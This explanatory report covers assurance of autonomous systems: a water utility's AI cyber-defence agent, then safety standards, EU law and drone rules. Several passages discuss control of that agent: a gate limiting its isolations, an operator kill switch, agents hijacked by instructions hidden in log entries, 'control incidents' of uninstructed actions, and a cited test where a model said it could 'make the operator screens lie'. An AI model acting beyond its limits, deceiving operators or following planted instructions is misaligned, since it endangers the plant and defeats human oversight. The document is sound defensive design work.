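Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a defender for a small emulated plant. The plant has three computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation) and two controllers, each running a water tank. The attacker starts in the office network, breaks into one of the three computers, learns how it commands the controllers and then tampers with the tanks. The defender can reset a computer, a tank process or everything at once.

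*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a defender that receives only six counts of network packets every 30 seconds. The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got and updates them with each new set of counts. Against three types of attack, it did nearly as well as a defender with full information about the network.

Le and Stadler collected 40,000 measurements in 14 days. Modelling the traffic in full would have taken about 100 million measurements, or 95 years at that pace, so they used a simpler model. The result is good for so little data, but the guesses depend on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real utility wouldn't have.

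The packet counts also don't include water levels, so the defender can't tell when resetting a tank's controls is safe. A reset may be harmless when the tank is half full and serious when it is nearly empty. Le and Stadler acknowledge that resets can disrupt operations but leave operational safety to future work. A utility could reasonably use such a system to estimate how far an intruder has got, but these results don't justify letting it reset anything in a live plant.

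### A case for the utility's agent

Isolating a computer is a smaller step than resetting a tank. In a case for allowing it, the top claim might be that the agent can isolate listed computers without asking first, at an acceptable risk. The context would specify the computers, the staff on each shift and the attackers considered. These attackers may take over the agent's server but not the gate. Five claims could support the top claim.

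| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Authority: the agent can isolate only listed computers, and never the last working control station | A proof of the gate's rules, and attempts to break each rule with the agent's own credentials |
| Reversibility: staff can reconnect any computer before its absence harms the process | Timed reconnections, and process engineers' figures for how long the plant can manage without each computer |
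| Wrong isolations: they disrupt the process no more than once in ten years | Replays of recorded alerts, staged incidents, and tests of each safeguard |
| Compromise: an intruder who controls the agent can cause only a tolerable disruption | Exercises in which testers take over the agent and try to do as much harm as possible |
| Takeover: operators can stop the agent and undo its actions without its help | Unannounced drills, some at night and some with the network down |

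The claim about authority is the easiest to prove because it concerns the gate rather than the agent, and a gate with a dozen rules is small enough to verify formally. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. The gate should therefore check every request and confirm that another control station is working by contacting it rather than looking it up in an inventory.

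Whether an isolation can be undone in time depends on the physical process as well as the computer. Suppose operators need ten minutes to notice that a machine was wrongly isolated and five to reconnect it. If they can safely lose a screen for 30 minutes, they have 15 minutes to spare. If the plant can do without its chlorine dosing computer for only ten minutes, a 15-minute recovery is too slow, and the agent should not be allowed to isolate that computer. A timer that reconnected machines automatically would limit the harm from mistakes, but an intruder could wait for it to expire. It would be better for the timer to alert an engineer.

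To test the claim about compromise, the testers should assume that the intruder controls everything the agent does. Without a limit, the intruder could disconnect all the listed computers within seconds, so the gate could allow only two isolations at a time. The same cap also limits the damage if someone outside provokes the agent with suspicious traffic.

But a real attack may spread to more than two machines. For that case, the gate could allow one larger action, cutting the conduit between the offices and the plant. A hijacked agent could also cut the conduit, so the utility has to show that the plant runs safely without it. The intruder might also make the agent do nothing, which is a good reason to keep the utility's other alarms.

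Operators need a way to take over that doesn't depend on a network the agent can cut, such as a wall switch that disconnects the agent from the gate. Twenty successful drills in a row would show only that the switch fails less than about 14 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. The switch should therefore be simple enough that the safety case can rely mainly on its design.

### Two disruptions a year

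The claim about wrong isolations needs figures, and these are invented for illustration. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 alerts a year and 0.5 per cent of them wrongly lead it to isolate a computer. Of those computers, 4 per cent are ones the process needs. Without further safeguards, the result is

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.04 = 2 disruptions a year

If the utility can tolerate one disruption every ten years, other safeguards must cut the rate twentyfold, from two a year to 0.1. The gate's list might exclude the computers involved in nine out of ten of these disruptions, which leaves 0.2 a year. Confirming that another machine can take over might prevent half of the rest, which meets the target of 0.1.

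This works only if the second safeguard catches mistakes that the first one misses. If both rely on the same out-of-date inventory, the second may catch none of those mistakes, and the utility would then have a disruption every five years.

The starting figure is uncertain too. If a year's trial without these safeguards produced two disruptions, the utility could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 6.3 a year. The safeguards might then have to cut that rate 63-fold to reach one disruption in ten years, or one in 100,000 alerts. Testing the finished system as a whole would be even harder, because the utility would need 300,000 representative alerts, or thirty years' worth, without a disruption.

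Testing the parts separately is more practical. Replaying a year of harmless alerts would produce about 50 wrong isolations, enough for a fair estimate of the 0.5 per cent rate of wrong isolations. Engineers can check the list without statistics, by walking round the plant and seeing what each computer does. Neither check covers a deliberate attacker, who can cause wrong isolations at will, and only the gate's fixed limits help against that.

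The target disruption rate also has to be reasonable compared with the rate of attacks the agent prevents. Suppose the utility expects one attack on its pumps every ten years and the agent would stop all of them. If the agent causes two disruptions a year, it causes twenty for each attack it stops, compared with one if it causes a disruption every ten years.

### Does approval help when seconds count?

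The obvious extra safeguard is to have a person approve each isolation. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as system resets. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

If five of the 10,000 alerts are real intrusions and the agent acts on all five, it would make about 55 requests a year, or roughly one a week, which is a light workload for a human reviewer. But about 50 of those requests would be wrong. The reviewer may come to expect false alarms and reject a real one, or stop paying attention and approve everything.

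If the approver rejects 80 per cent of the wrong requests and 10 per cent of the right ones, disruptions fall from two a year to 0.4. This is a fivefold cut, well short of the twentyfold target. The approver also rejects one correct containment request every two years. For approval alone to meet the target, the approver would have to reject 95 per cent of the wrong requests.

Whether a person can approve the agent's action in time depends on who is available. If the agent detects an intruder six minutes into a 16-minute attack and the on-call engineer needs 15 minutes to log in, approval comes five minutes after the attack ends. In a control room staffed day and night, an operator might answer in two minutes, so asking would cause little delay.

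Approvers also need information that the intruder can't alter. In Booz Allen's test, a model that had reached the plant's control software noted that it could "make the operator screens lie". An operator who relies on those screens to judge a request might then reject a correct one. Calling the pumping station or reading a gauge on the wall would be a better check.

The utility also has to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers. The agencies' general advice is that an agent in doubt should stop and refer the matter to a person, but an attack continues while a cyber agent waits. It makes sense for the agent to isolate a billing laptop after a minute without a reply, but it is probably safer to leave the operators' main screen connected and sound an alarm.

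Approving actions in advance avoids much of this difficulty. Before an incident, staff can decide with the process engineers which machines the agent may isolate and under what conditions. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what a team can isolate without breaking production and what harm would result from doing nothing. However, staff can approve actions only for situations they have thought of.

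### Grades of authority

The utility can give the agent more freedom in some places than in others. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and increasing an agent's independence in stages. The water utility could use the following grades.

| Grade | Example | Who decides | What the utility should establish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Explain an alert and suggest a response | A person, who also carries it out | How often the advice is right |
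| Ask | Prepare to isolate an operator's screen | An operator, each time | That operators reject bad requests in drills |
| Act on one machine | Isolate a billing laptop | The agent, under a rule that staff approved in advance | The rate of wrong isolations and the time to reconnect |
| Act at the boundary | Cut the conduit between offices and plant | The agent, under a rule that the plant manager approved | That the plant runs safely without the connection |
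| Never | Change a controller's program, reach the shutdown system, delete logs or alter its own permissions | People only | That the agent has no technical means of doing it |

Some commercial products already work at the lowest grade. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) describes a tool that answers analysts' questions about threats and leaves the final decision to them. Bad advice from such a tool can still cause harm, but a person has a chance to notice the mistake.

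Authority should be graded for each action and plant state, not for the agent as a whole. Cutting the conduit may be safe on most days but unsafe while a contractor is repairing the pumps through a remote connection. An agent should also be able to lose authority. After a wrong isolation, or whenever the supplier changes its model, it could be required to ask for approval until it passes its tests again.

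Current evidence could support letting an agent isolate ordinary office computers without approval, provided the utility has tested the agent on its own network. Letting an agent cut the conduit is a plausible next step for a plant that regularly practises running without that connection. Nothing published so far makes a good case for letting an agent reset controllers without approval.

### When the agent is the incident

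The utility also needs a plan for when its agent does something it shouldn't. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence agents" is the US agencies' term for generative models that can use tools to act.

The practices are mainly for developers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes where developers test models. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) mentions a particular concern with unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. But the agencies note that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, and many would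 suit a utility.

The agencies recommend giving agents the least access they need, restricting network connections to an approved list and building a way to stop an agent quickly. Developers should expect agents to often find and exploit badly configured systems. People and AI systems should both try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them, but only where an AI tester that strays from its task couldn't harm critical systems, which rules out testing in a live water plant.

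The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If the utility's agent asked to isolate the last control station and the gate refused, the event would probably be a near-miss and worth investigating. An ordinary wrong isolation would probably be neither, since the agent had permission to do it. The utility should record wrong isolations separately, because otherwise it could have 50 a year and report no incidents.

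Hijacking also falls outside the definition. If an attacker hides instructions in a log entry and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the event is an ordinary cyberattack. A hijacked agent means investigators have an intruder to find, while an uninstructed action casts doubt on every copy of the model. Staff won't know which has happened in the first few minutes, so in both cases they should start by disconnecting the agent from the gate, preserving the logs and listing every machine it has isolated.

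A utility's record of isolations can prevent an overreaction to an AI incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't establish the extent of such an incident may suspend far more than necessary. The utility should keep this record where the agent can't change it.

The US agencies also want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent. At the water utility this could take days, and the attack that prompted the agent to act might still be under way. The plan therefore needs a ready substitute for the agent, such as a short set of fixed isolation rules and an extra engineer on the night shift.

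## Which technical standards apply?

The water utility had to choose an acceptable failure rate for its agent. In older industries, engineers can often take such a figure from a technical standard, along with test methods that assessors already trust. But most safety standards assume that people wrote the controller from a specification, that it stays the same until they change it, and that it controls a single machine. Training a controller on data undermines the first assumption, learning in service also undermines the second, and the third does not hold for a swarm.

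### Software written from a specification

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), though it has a reputation for banning AI. An annex to its software part grades dozens of techniques by SIL. The current second edition, IEC (2010), grades two of them NR, for "not recommended", from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, identify these as AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration. At SIL 1 the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI-based fault correction, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI at work*.

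A team may still use a technique rated NR if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees. The entry on AI covers only software that corrects faults in the control system itself, for example by working out what a broken sensor would have read. Braband and Schäbe argue that a neural network doing the controller's ordinary job is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. If they are right, the entry doesn't apply to most trained controllers.

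Dynamic reconfiguration is a bigger obstacle for swarms. It means detecting failed hardware and moving its work to hardware that still functions, as when drones take over a failed neighbour's search area. This is harmless if the drones are only searching, but the standard advises against it from SIL 2 upwards if they share a safety function this way, such as tracking where people are.

Deleting both entries wouldn't make a trained controller easy to approve, because most of the annex's other techniques help people avoid mistakes in specifications, designs and code, while a network's behaviour comes mainly from its data. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose treating a network's wrong outputs like random hardware failures and giving them a share of the permitted failure rate.

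Suppose a SIL 2 function that detects people may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, and engineers reserve 40 per cent of that for the network. If the machine meets a person ten times an hour, the network may miss at most

(0.4 × 10⁻⁶) / 10 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ of those people

or one in 25 million. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 75 million encounters without a miss, all representative of real use. Braband and Schäbe concede that failure-free hours on the scale the standard needs are hard to accumulate, so they also want assessors to analyse the model itself. Becker and colleagues call this kind of probabilistic criterion as promising as it is controversial.

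### Sorting AI by its job

ISO and IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, sorts uses of AI much more finely. It grades each use by how closely the AI is involved in safety, and its example table shows where a system may keep learning after release. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | The AI's role | Learning in service? |
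|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but only for tasks such as diagnostics | No |
| B1 and B2 | A tool that engineers use while developing the system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | Possible |

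The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology, such as a simple formula with hand-set parameters, under existing standards. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up for what the standards lack. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep-learning models usually belong to class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them can be class I.

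A network's class therefore depends partly on which verification tools are available. Engineers have a good argument for class II if a verifier can check the network across its whole input range. This is possible for a small pump controller, but not yet for a drone's camera-based detector.

TR 5469 also gives a robot that adjusts its own weights as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, so the "not recommended" entry may apply to learning in service. The report treats regular updates under a managed process separately. It recommends planning during development for foreseeable changes, including a protocol for changing the model, similar to the advance plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices.

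For the water utility, the important boundary is between levels C and D. A cyber agent that can disconnect the operators' screens affects safety indirectly, even though it isn't part of the shutdown system. To argue for level D, the utility would have to show that the gate between the agent and the network switches prevents the agent from affecting safety functions. The report gives no method for controlling an attacker's actions, so the utility would still need a security standard such as IEC 62443.

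### The next edition of IEC 61508

TR 5469 is only informative, but the 2025 draft of IEC 61508's general part uses its classes to set the standard's scope. That scope, which appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software directly, and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new series of AI requirements. For class III, the draft applies SILs to the hardware that runs the software but provides no route to compliance for the software itself.

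Engineers would then have a recognised route for some trained controllers, instead of having to justify an exception. The new edition isn't complete yet. IEC registered the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on the general part, IEC (2026), closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TR 5469 records that both "not recommended" entries are under review, but they remain in force until the new edition replaces them.

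The draft of the software part is also less clear than the general part. The scope clause on BSI's page for Part 3 lists classes II and III, but it is unclear whether the standard covers them. A team planning a class III controller shouldn't rely on that wording.

The new edition of IEC 61508 also depends on TS 22440, which may not be ready. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for teams to use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, it will refer manufacturers of class II systems to unfinished requirements.

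### One robot, or several in a cell

Machinery standards come in three types. Type A covers general principles, and its only standard is ISO 12100, on assessing and reducing risk. Each Type B standard covers one aspect of safety across many machines. ISO 13849, for example, sets performance levels from a to e for the safety-related parts of control systems. Each Type C standard gives detailed requirements for one kind of machine, and Becker and colleagues consider these the most important in practice.

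The main type C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation. The new edition states its functional safety requirements more explicitly, adds some on cybersecurity, and absorbs earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. One method in that guidance sets a minimum distance between a robot and a person. In simplified form it is

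S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + b + c

Here vₕ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, tᵣ is the robot's reaction time, tₛ its stopping time, b its braking distance and c an allowance for reach and sensor error. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². Braking then takes 0.5 seconds and covers 0.375 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s and c is 0.2 metres, S is about 2 metres.

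*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse where a monitor applied this kind of distance rule to an overhead robot and a human operator. The rule applies to one robot and one person at a time, so two mobile robots could each stop the required two metres from someone and together block the only way out of an aisle.

Some robot safety standards cover groups of robots, but they do not cover emergent behaviour. ISO 10218-2 covers cells in which several robots work together. ISO 3691-4 (2023) covers driverless industrial trucks "and their systems", including how to prepare the areas where they drive. The American standard R15.08-2 (2023) covers installing a whole fleet of industrial mobile robots at a site. The 2023 claim by Abeywickrama and colleagues that robot safety standards cover only individual robots is therefore too strong, although it is right about emergent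 behaviour.

But these standards treat a group as a layout that an integrator can design and inspect. They don't set limits or describe tests for behaviour that exists only in the group, such as the share of robots standing still near an exit. They also don't explain how to check a swarm of fifty after testing a swarm of five.

The cloakroom swarm would fit even less well, because ISO 3691-4 excludes areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, as most party guests would be. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants, and lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard. It is probably the closest match, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely, but it still addresses individual robots rather than the swarm as a whole.

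### Learning ends before take-off

In aviation, SAE's ARP4754B (2023) covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, while RTCA's DO-178C (2011) covers the software. ARP4754B lets manufacturers develop part of a system to a lower development assurance level (DAL) if a failure would occur only when an independent part also went wrong. For a hazardous failure, one part can be at DAL D if the other meets DAL B. For a catastrophic failure, one part must be at DAL A and the other at DAL C, or both must be at DAL B.

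Giacomossi and colleagues propose a swarm coordinator at DAL D and a monitor at DAL B. This combination satisfies this rule for the crash of one drone but not for a collision of several, which corrupted flight paths from the coordinator could help cause. To use the rule for a collision, which is a catastrophic hazard, the designers would have to raise the coordinator to DAL B, or raise the coordinator to DAL C and the monitor to DAL A. Even raising the coordinator only to DAL C would increase the number of DO-178C objectives for its software from 26 to 62.

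DO-178C fits trained networks poorly because it relies on tracing code to requirements and measuring how much code the tests exercise. At DAL A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A rule such as "brake if the path is blocked and either the drone is moving or the wind is strong" has three conditions and eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

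The only kind of decision in a neural network's code may be whether a sum is above zero. A single input to a large network makes some sums positive and others negative, so one test can achieve perfect code coverage, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. That test would provide almost no evidence about what the network does.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine-learning models, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. The drafts add a development process for the trained model, covering its operating conditions, data, training and verification. Developers then implement the finished model under the existing software and hardware standards. The drafts cover models that finish training before release and leave models that keep learning in operation for later work.

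None of these documents therefore gives a manufacturer a route to approval for a network that learns in flight. DO-178C doesn't explicitly ban learning in flight, and a classical adaptive controller that tunes a few numbers by a fixed formula might satisfy it, because engineers can write that formula as a requirement. A learning program could also meet every objective for its code, but that wouldn't show what the program might learn. Networks have learned in flight on experimental aircraft, whose test pilots can accept risks that passengers can't. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* describes trials of an MD-11 airliner in which a neural network, trained beforehand, also adapted during flight.

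### The standards side by side

IEEE 7009 (2024) depends less on how engineers build the controller, because it covers what happens after something goes wrong. It sets out methods for designing fail-safe mechanisms and for grading a system's ability to fail safely on a scale from weak to strong. A team could use it whether the controller is frozen or still learning. For a swarm, the team would have to define the whole group as the system, because a stop that is safe for one robot can endanger the others.

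| Standard | What it covers | Frozen controllers | Controllers that learn in service | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems in any industry | Possible, but few of its methods fit | Hard to justify from SIL 2 upwards | No specific methods |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), with TS 22440 in preparation | AI in or near safety functions | Covered, by class and usage level | Only when separated from safety functions | No specific methods |
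| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | No specific route | No specific route | Several robots in a designed cell |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Wrong decisions count as a hazard | No specific route | Individual robots |
| ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Driverless industrial trucks | No specific route | No specific route | Trucks and their site, but not emergent behaviour |
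| ARP4754B (2023) | Aircraft and their systems | Through development assurance | No specific route | One aircraft |
| DO-178C (2011) | Aircraft software | Fits the code better than the trained behaviour | No specific route | No specific methods |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (drafts) | Machine learning in aviation | The main subject | Left for later | No specific methods |
| IEEE 7009 (2024) | Fail-safe design | Usable | Usable | Only if the team treats the group as one system |

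### A warehouse with a learned traffic planner

Suppose 200 driverless trucks carry goods around a warehouse where people also work, and a central server plans their routes with a neural network trained on past traffic. This fleet is not a true swarm, but it has many of the same problems with standards.

The requirements are clearest for individual trucks. ISO 3691-4 covers each truck's brakes, speed control and detection of people. It requires performance level d for detecting people, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 200 trucks each run for 5,000 hours a year, they run for a million hours in total, so a site where every truck complies could still have almost one such failure a year. The standard sets no separate limit for the site. A failure would hurt someone only if a person got in the truck's way before anybody noticed the fault.

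If some trucks carry robot arms, ISO 10218 covers the arms. IEC 62443 can guide network security. VDA 5050, a specification from the German car industry, defines the messages between the trucks and the server, but it is not a safety standard.

No machine standard specifically covers the planner. IEC 61508 would apply if the planner performed a safety function, but the supplier can reasonably argue that it doesn't, because every truck stops for people regardless of the planner's commands. Benjumea and colleagues similarly separate their nuclear inspection robot's navigation from its safety system.

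But the planner affects how often the trucks have to stop for people. Suppose a truck's detector fails to stop it once in 10 million encounters, and the fleet has 100,000 encounters a year. The fleet would then have one collision every 100 years. If the planner learns a shortcut through the packing area and encounters rise to a million a year, the fleet would have one every ten years, even though every truck still meets ISO 3691-4 and nobody has changed a safety-rated part.

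TR 5469 gives an AI technique that changes the number of demands on a safety system as an example of usage level C. The planner should therefore finish learning before release. The operator could let it keep learning after release by adding a small, fixed program that limits how many trucks may enter the packing area and keeps them away from fire exits. Engineers would then base their calculations on the heaviest traffic the program allows, which would support an argument for level D. IEC 61508 would apply to the program because it would perform a safety function.

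The standards would still leave some problems uncovered. A retrained planner might send twice as many trucks past a blind corner without any truck changing in a way that required a new check. If two suppliers' fleets shared the floor, their trucks could block one another even though each planner worked correctly. Becker and colleagues also describe a case where route planning treats automated vehicles and forklift drivers differently. If the drivers always have to wait, they may take risks to save time, and checking the trucks against a truck standard would not reveal that route planning was the cause.

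The integrator has to find these problems during the risk assessment for the whole site. ISO 12100 supplies the general method, but the integrator has to choose the limits and the tests.

### Are new standards needed for swarms?

Abeywickrama and colleagues see a need for new standards and for assurance processes that continue after design, including certification at run time. Common tests would help, because at present one team can limit stationary robots to 10 per cent of a swarm and another to 30 per cent, and an assessor has no agreed basis for choosing between them.

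The alternative is to keep the existing standards and use an assurance case for whatever they leave out. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that simple rules for choosing safety measures by safety integrity level (SIL) hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that teams choose measures for each system and argue that they are sufficient, and reports discussing this with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), also concludes that alternative safety arguments have to fill the gap, because there is no agreed good practice for AI yet.

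An assurance case seems enough for the warehouse, because engineers can turn the main group hazards into limits set on a central server and apply IEC 61508 to the program that enforces them. A true swarm has no central server. If twenty drones must keep at least one landing path clear, they all share that safety function, and each has only local information. An assurance case can describe this arrangement, but existing standards give little guidance on what safety integrity level (SIL) each drone's share should have, or how many drones can fail before the function is lost.

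That is a good reason to develop something new, but a full standard would be premature while hardly any swarms are in service. Standards usually take a long time because they need broad consensus. Becker and colleagues explain that a German DIN SPEC needs agreement only among its authors and can later become the basis for a standard. A DIN SPEC for swarms could define how to measure blocked exits, near-collisions and loss of contact, and require results for several swarm sizes. It could leave the acceptable limits to each assurance case until operators have enough experience to justify common ones.

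## What do the law and regulators require?

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but legal requirements determine whether anyone may sell or use a system. In the European Union, authorities presume that a product built to a "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Few of the main legal regimes were written with swarms or cyber agents in mind, so an operator first has to work out which ones apply.

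### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, so it would apply to warehouse trucks and to a swarm of cloakroom robots at a real event. It excludes aircraft and machines designed for temporary research use in a laboratory.

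The regulation lets a machine learn, but forbids any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, even during the learning phase. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A pump agent that can learn its own schedule but can't alter its water-level limits fits this approach well.

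Manufacturers may assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need a third-party assessment. Two of them cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, either as separate components or built into a machine. A truck's camera system that keeps learning to recognise people would therefore need an outside assessor, while a learned route planner with no safety function would not.

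The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A controller that learns in service clearly qualifies, but a frozen network arguably doesn't, because it stops evolving before release. A manufacturer with a frozen person-detector should ask an assessment body before relying on that reading. Even conventional person-detectors are on a second list, and their makers can self-assess only if they follow harmonised standards.

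The regulation's rules for groups of machines go further than many robot standards. Several machines count as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole towards the same end. The manufacturer must then assess the risks from their interactions, and a stop control must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The rules that a swarm's robots share seem to count as control even without a central computer, though the swarm's maker might dispute this. The regulation sets no limit for group behaviour such as robots gathering at a fire exit.

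Unlike aviation guidance, it also brings sabotage into the safety assessment. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazardous situation.

### Cybersecurity or safety?

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties include risk management, logging, human oversight and tests of accuracy and security. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready.

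| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Deadline for national laws under NIS2, the directive on the security of essential services |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties |
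| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in many regulated products, with matching rules for machinery |

The 2026 law also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

It is harder to say whether the water utility's agent is high-risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that monitors a grid's communication networks. But that system works independently of the operational technology and only alerts staff, whereas the utility's agent can disconnect the operators' screens.

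The amended act counts a component as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety. An agent that could leave chlorine dosing unmonitored seems to meet that definition. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat supervising another safety system as a safety function but still exclude AI used only for cybersecurity.

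The guidelines may change, and their examples are not always easy to tell apart. An AI system that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down part of a grid is high-risk, but one that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not. A utility should probably plan for high-risk status if its agent can isolate anything operators need to keep the process safe. The utility would have a better argument against that status if the agent could reach only office computers.

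The AI Act lets providers of most critical-infrastructure systems assess themselves, so high-risk status would not require an outside assessor. It would help a provider whose supplier changes its model without notice, because the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 law adds fines for breaching this duty, but the duty doesn't require the supplier to keep an old model available.

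Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage suppliers from redesigning old agents, which is an unfortunate incentive for a security product.

### Security duties for makers and operators

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks. It puts intrusion detection and prevention systems in a class that requires outside assessment, and a commercial defence agent would probably belong in that class. So an agent that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk, because it is a cybersecurity tool, may face a stricter check under the Cyber Resilience Act.

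That check concerns security, but one requirement comes close to addressing wrong isolations. A product must minimise its own harmful effects on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. An agent that kept disconnecting healthy machines would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The act would not cover a utility that wrote an agent purely for its own use, because the utility wouldn't be placing a product on the market.

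NIS2 applies to operators, including most medium-sized and large water and energy companies. Their senior managers must approve and oversee security measures, and may be liable for failures to comply. Operators must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Any event that compromises the availability of a network or its services can count as an incident, even if there was no intruder. If the agent stopped the pumps by mistake and seriously disrupted the water supply, the utility would probably have to report it.

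### One pilot, many drones

In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones forbid one person from flying more than one at a time. The FAA can waive this rule if the applicant shows that the flight would be safe under the waiver's conditions. A light show with one pilot and 500 drones, like the one in Orlando, needs such a waiver.

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones also need an individual waiver to fly out of the pilot's sight. A single pilot searching a hillside with twenty drones could therefore need permission both to fly that many and to fly them out of sight.

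In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. DLA Piper (2025) describes it as a move from a patchwork of waivers and exemptions to performance-based rules. The final rule was due on 1 February 2026 but was delayed, which DroneXL (2026) attributes to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way at low altitude. The FAA sent its final version for White House review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

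Under the proposal, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from pre-designated sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The site requirement suits a parcel depot, but a rescue team may have to launch from whichever car park is nearest. Unless the final rule allows such launches, some searches could still need a waiver.

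### Twenty drones through SORA

European operators whose flights are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full certification usually apply for authorisation using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method. It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk to other aircraft to give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence.

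The example below applies the ten steps of SORA 2.5 to twenty hypothetical search drones, each one to three metres across and flying at up to 10 m/s.

| Step | Result for the search |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the operation | Twenty drones fly out of sight below 120 metres, over fewer than 50 people per square kilometre |
| 2. Find the initial ground risk | Class 4, from the drone's size and speed and the population density |
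| 3. Reduce the ground risk | The team claims no reduction, so it stays at 4 |
| 4. Find the initial air risk | Class b, for low flight in uncontrolled rural airspace |
| 5. Reduce the air risk by planning | The team claims no reduction, so it stays at b |
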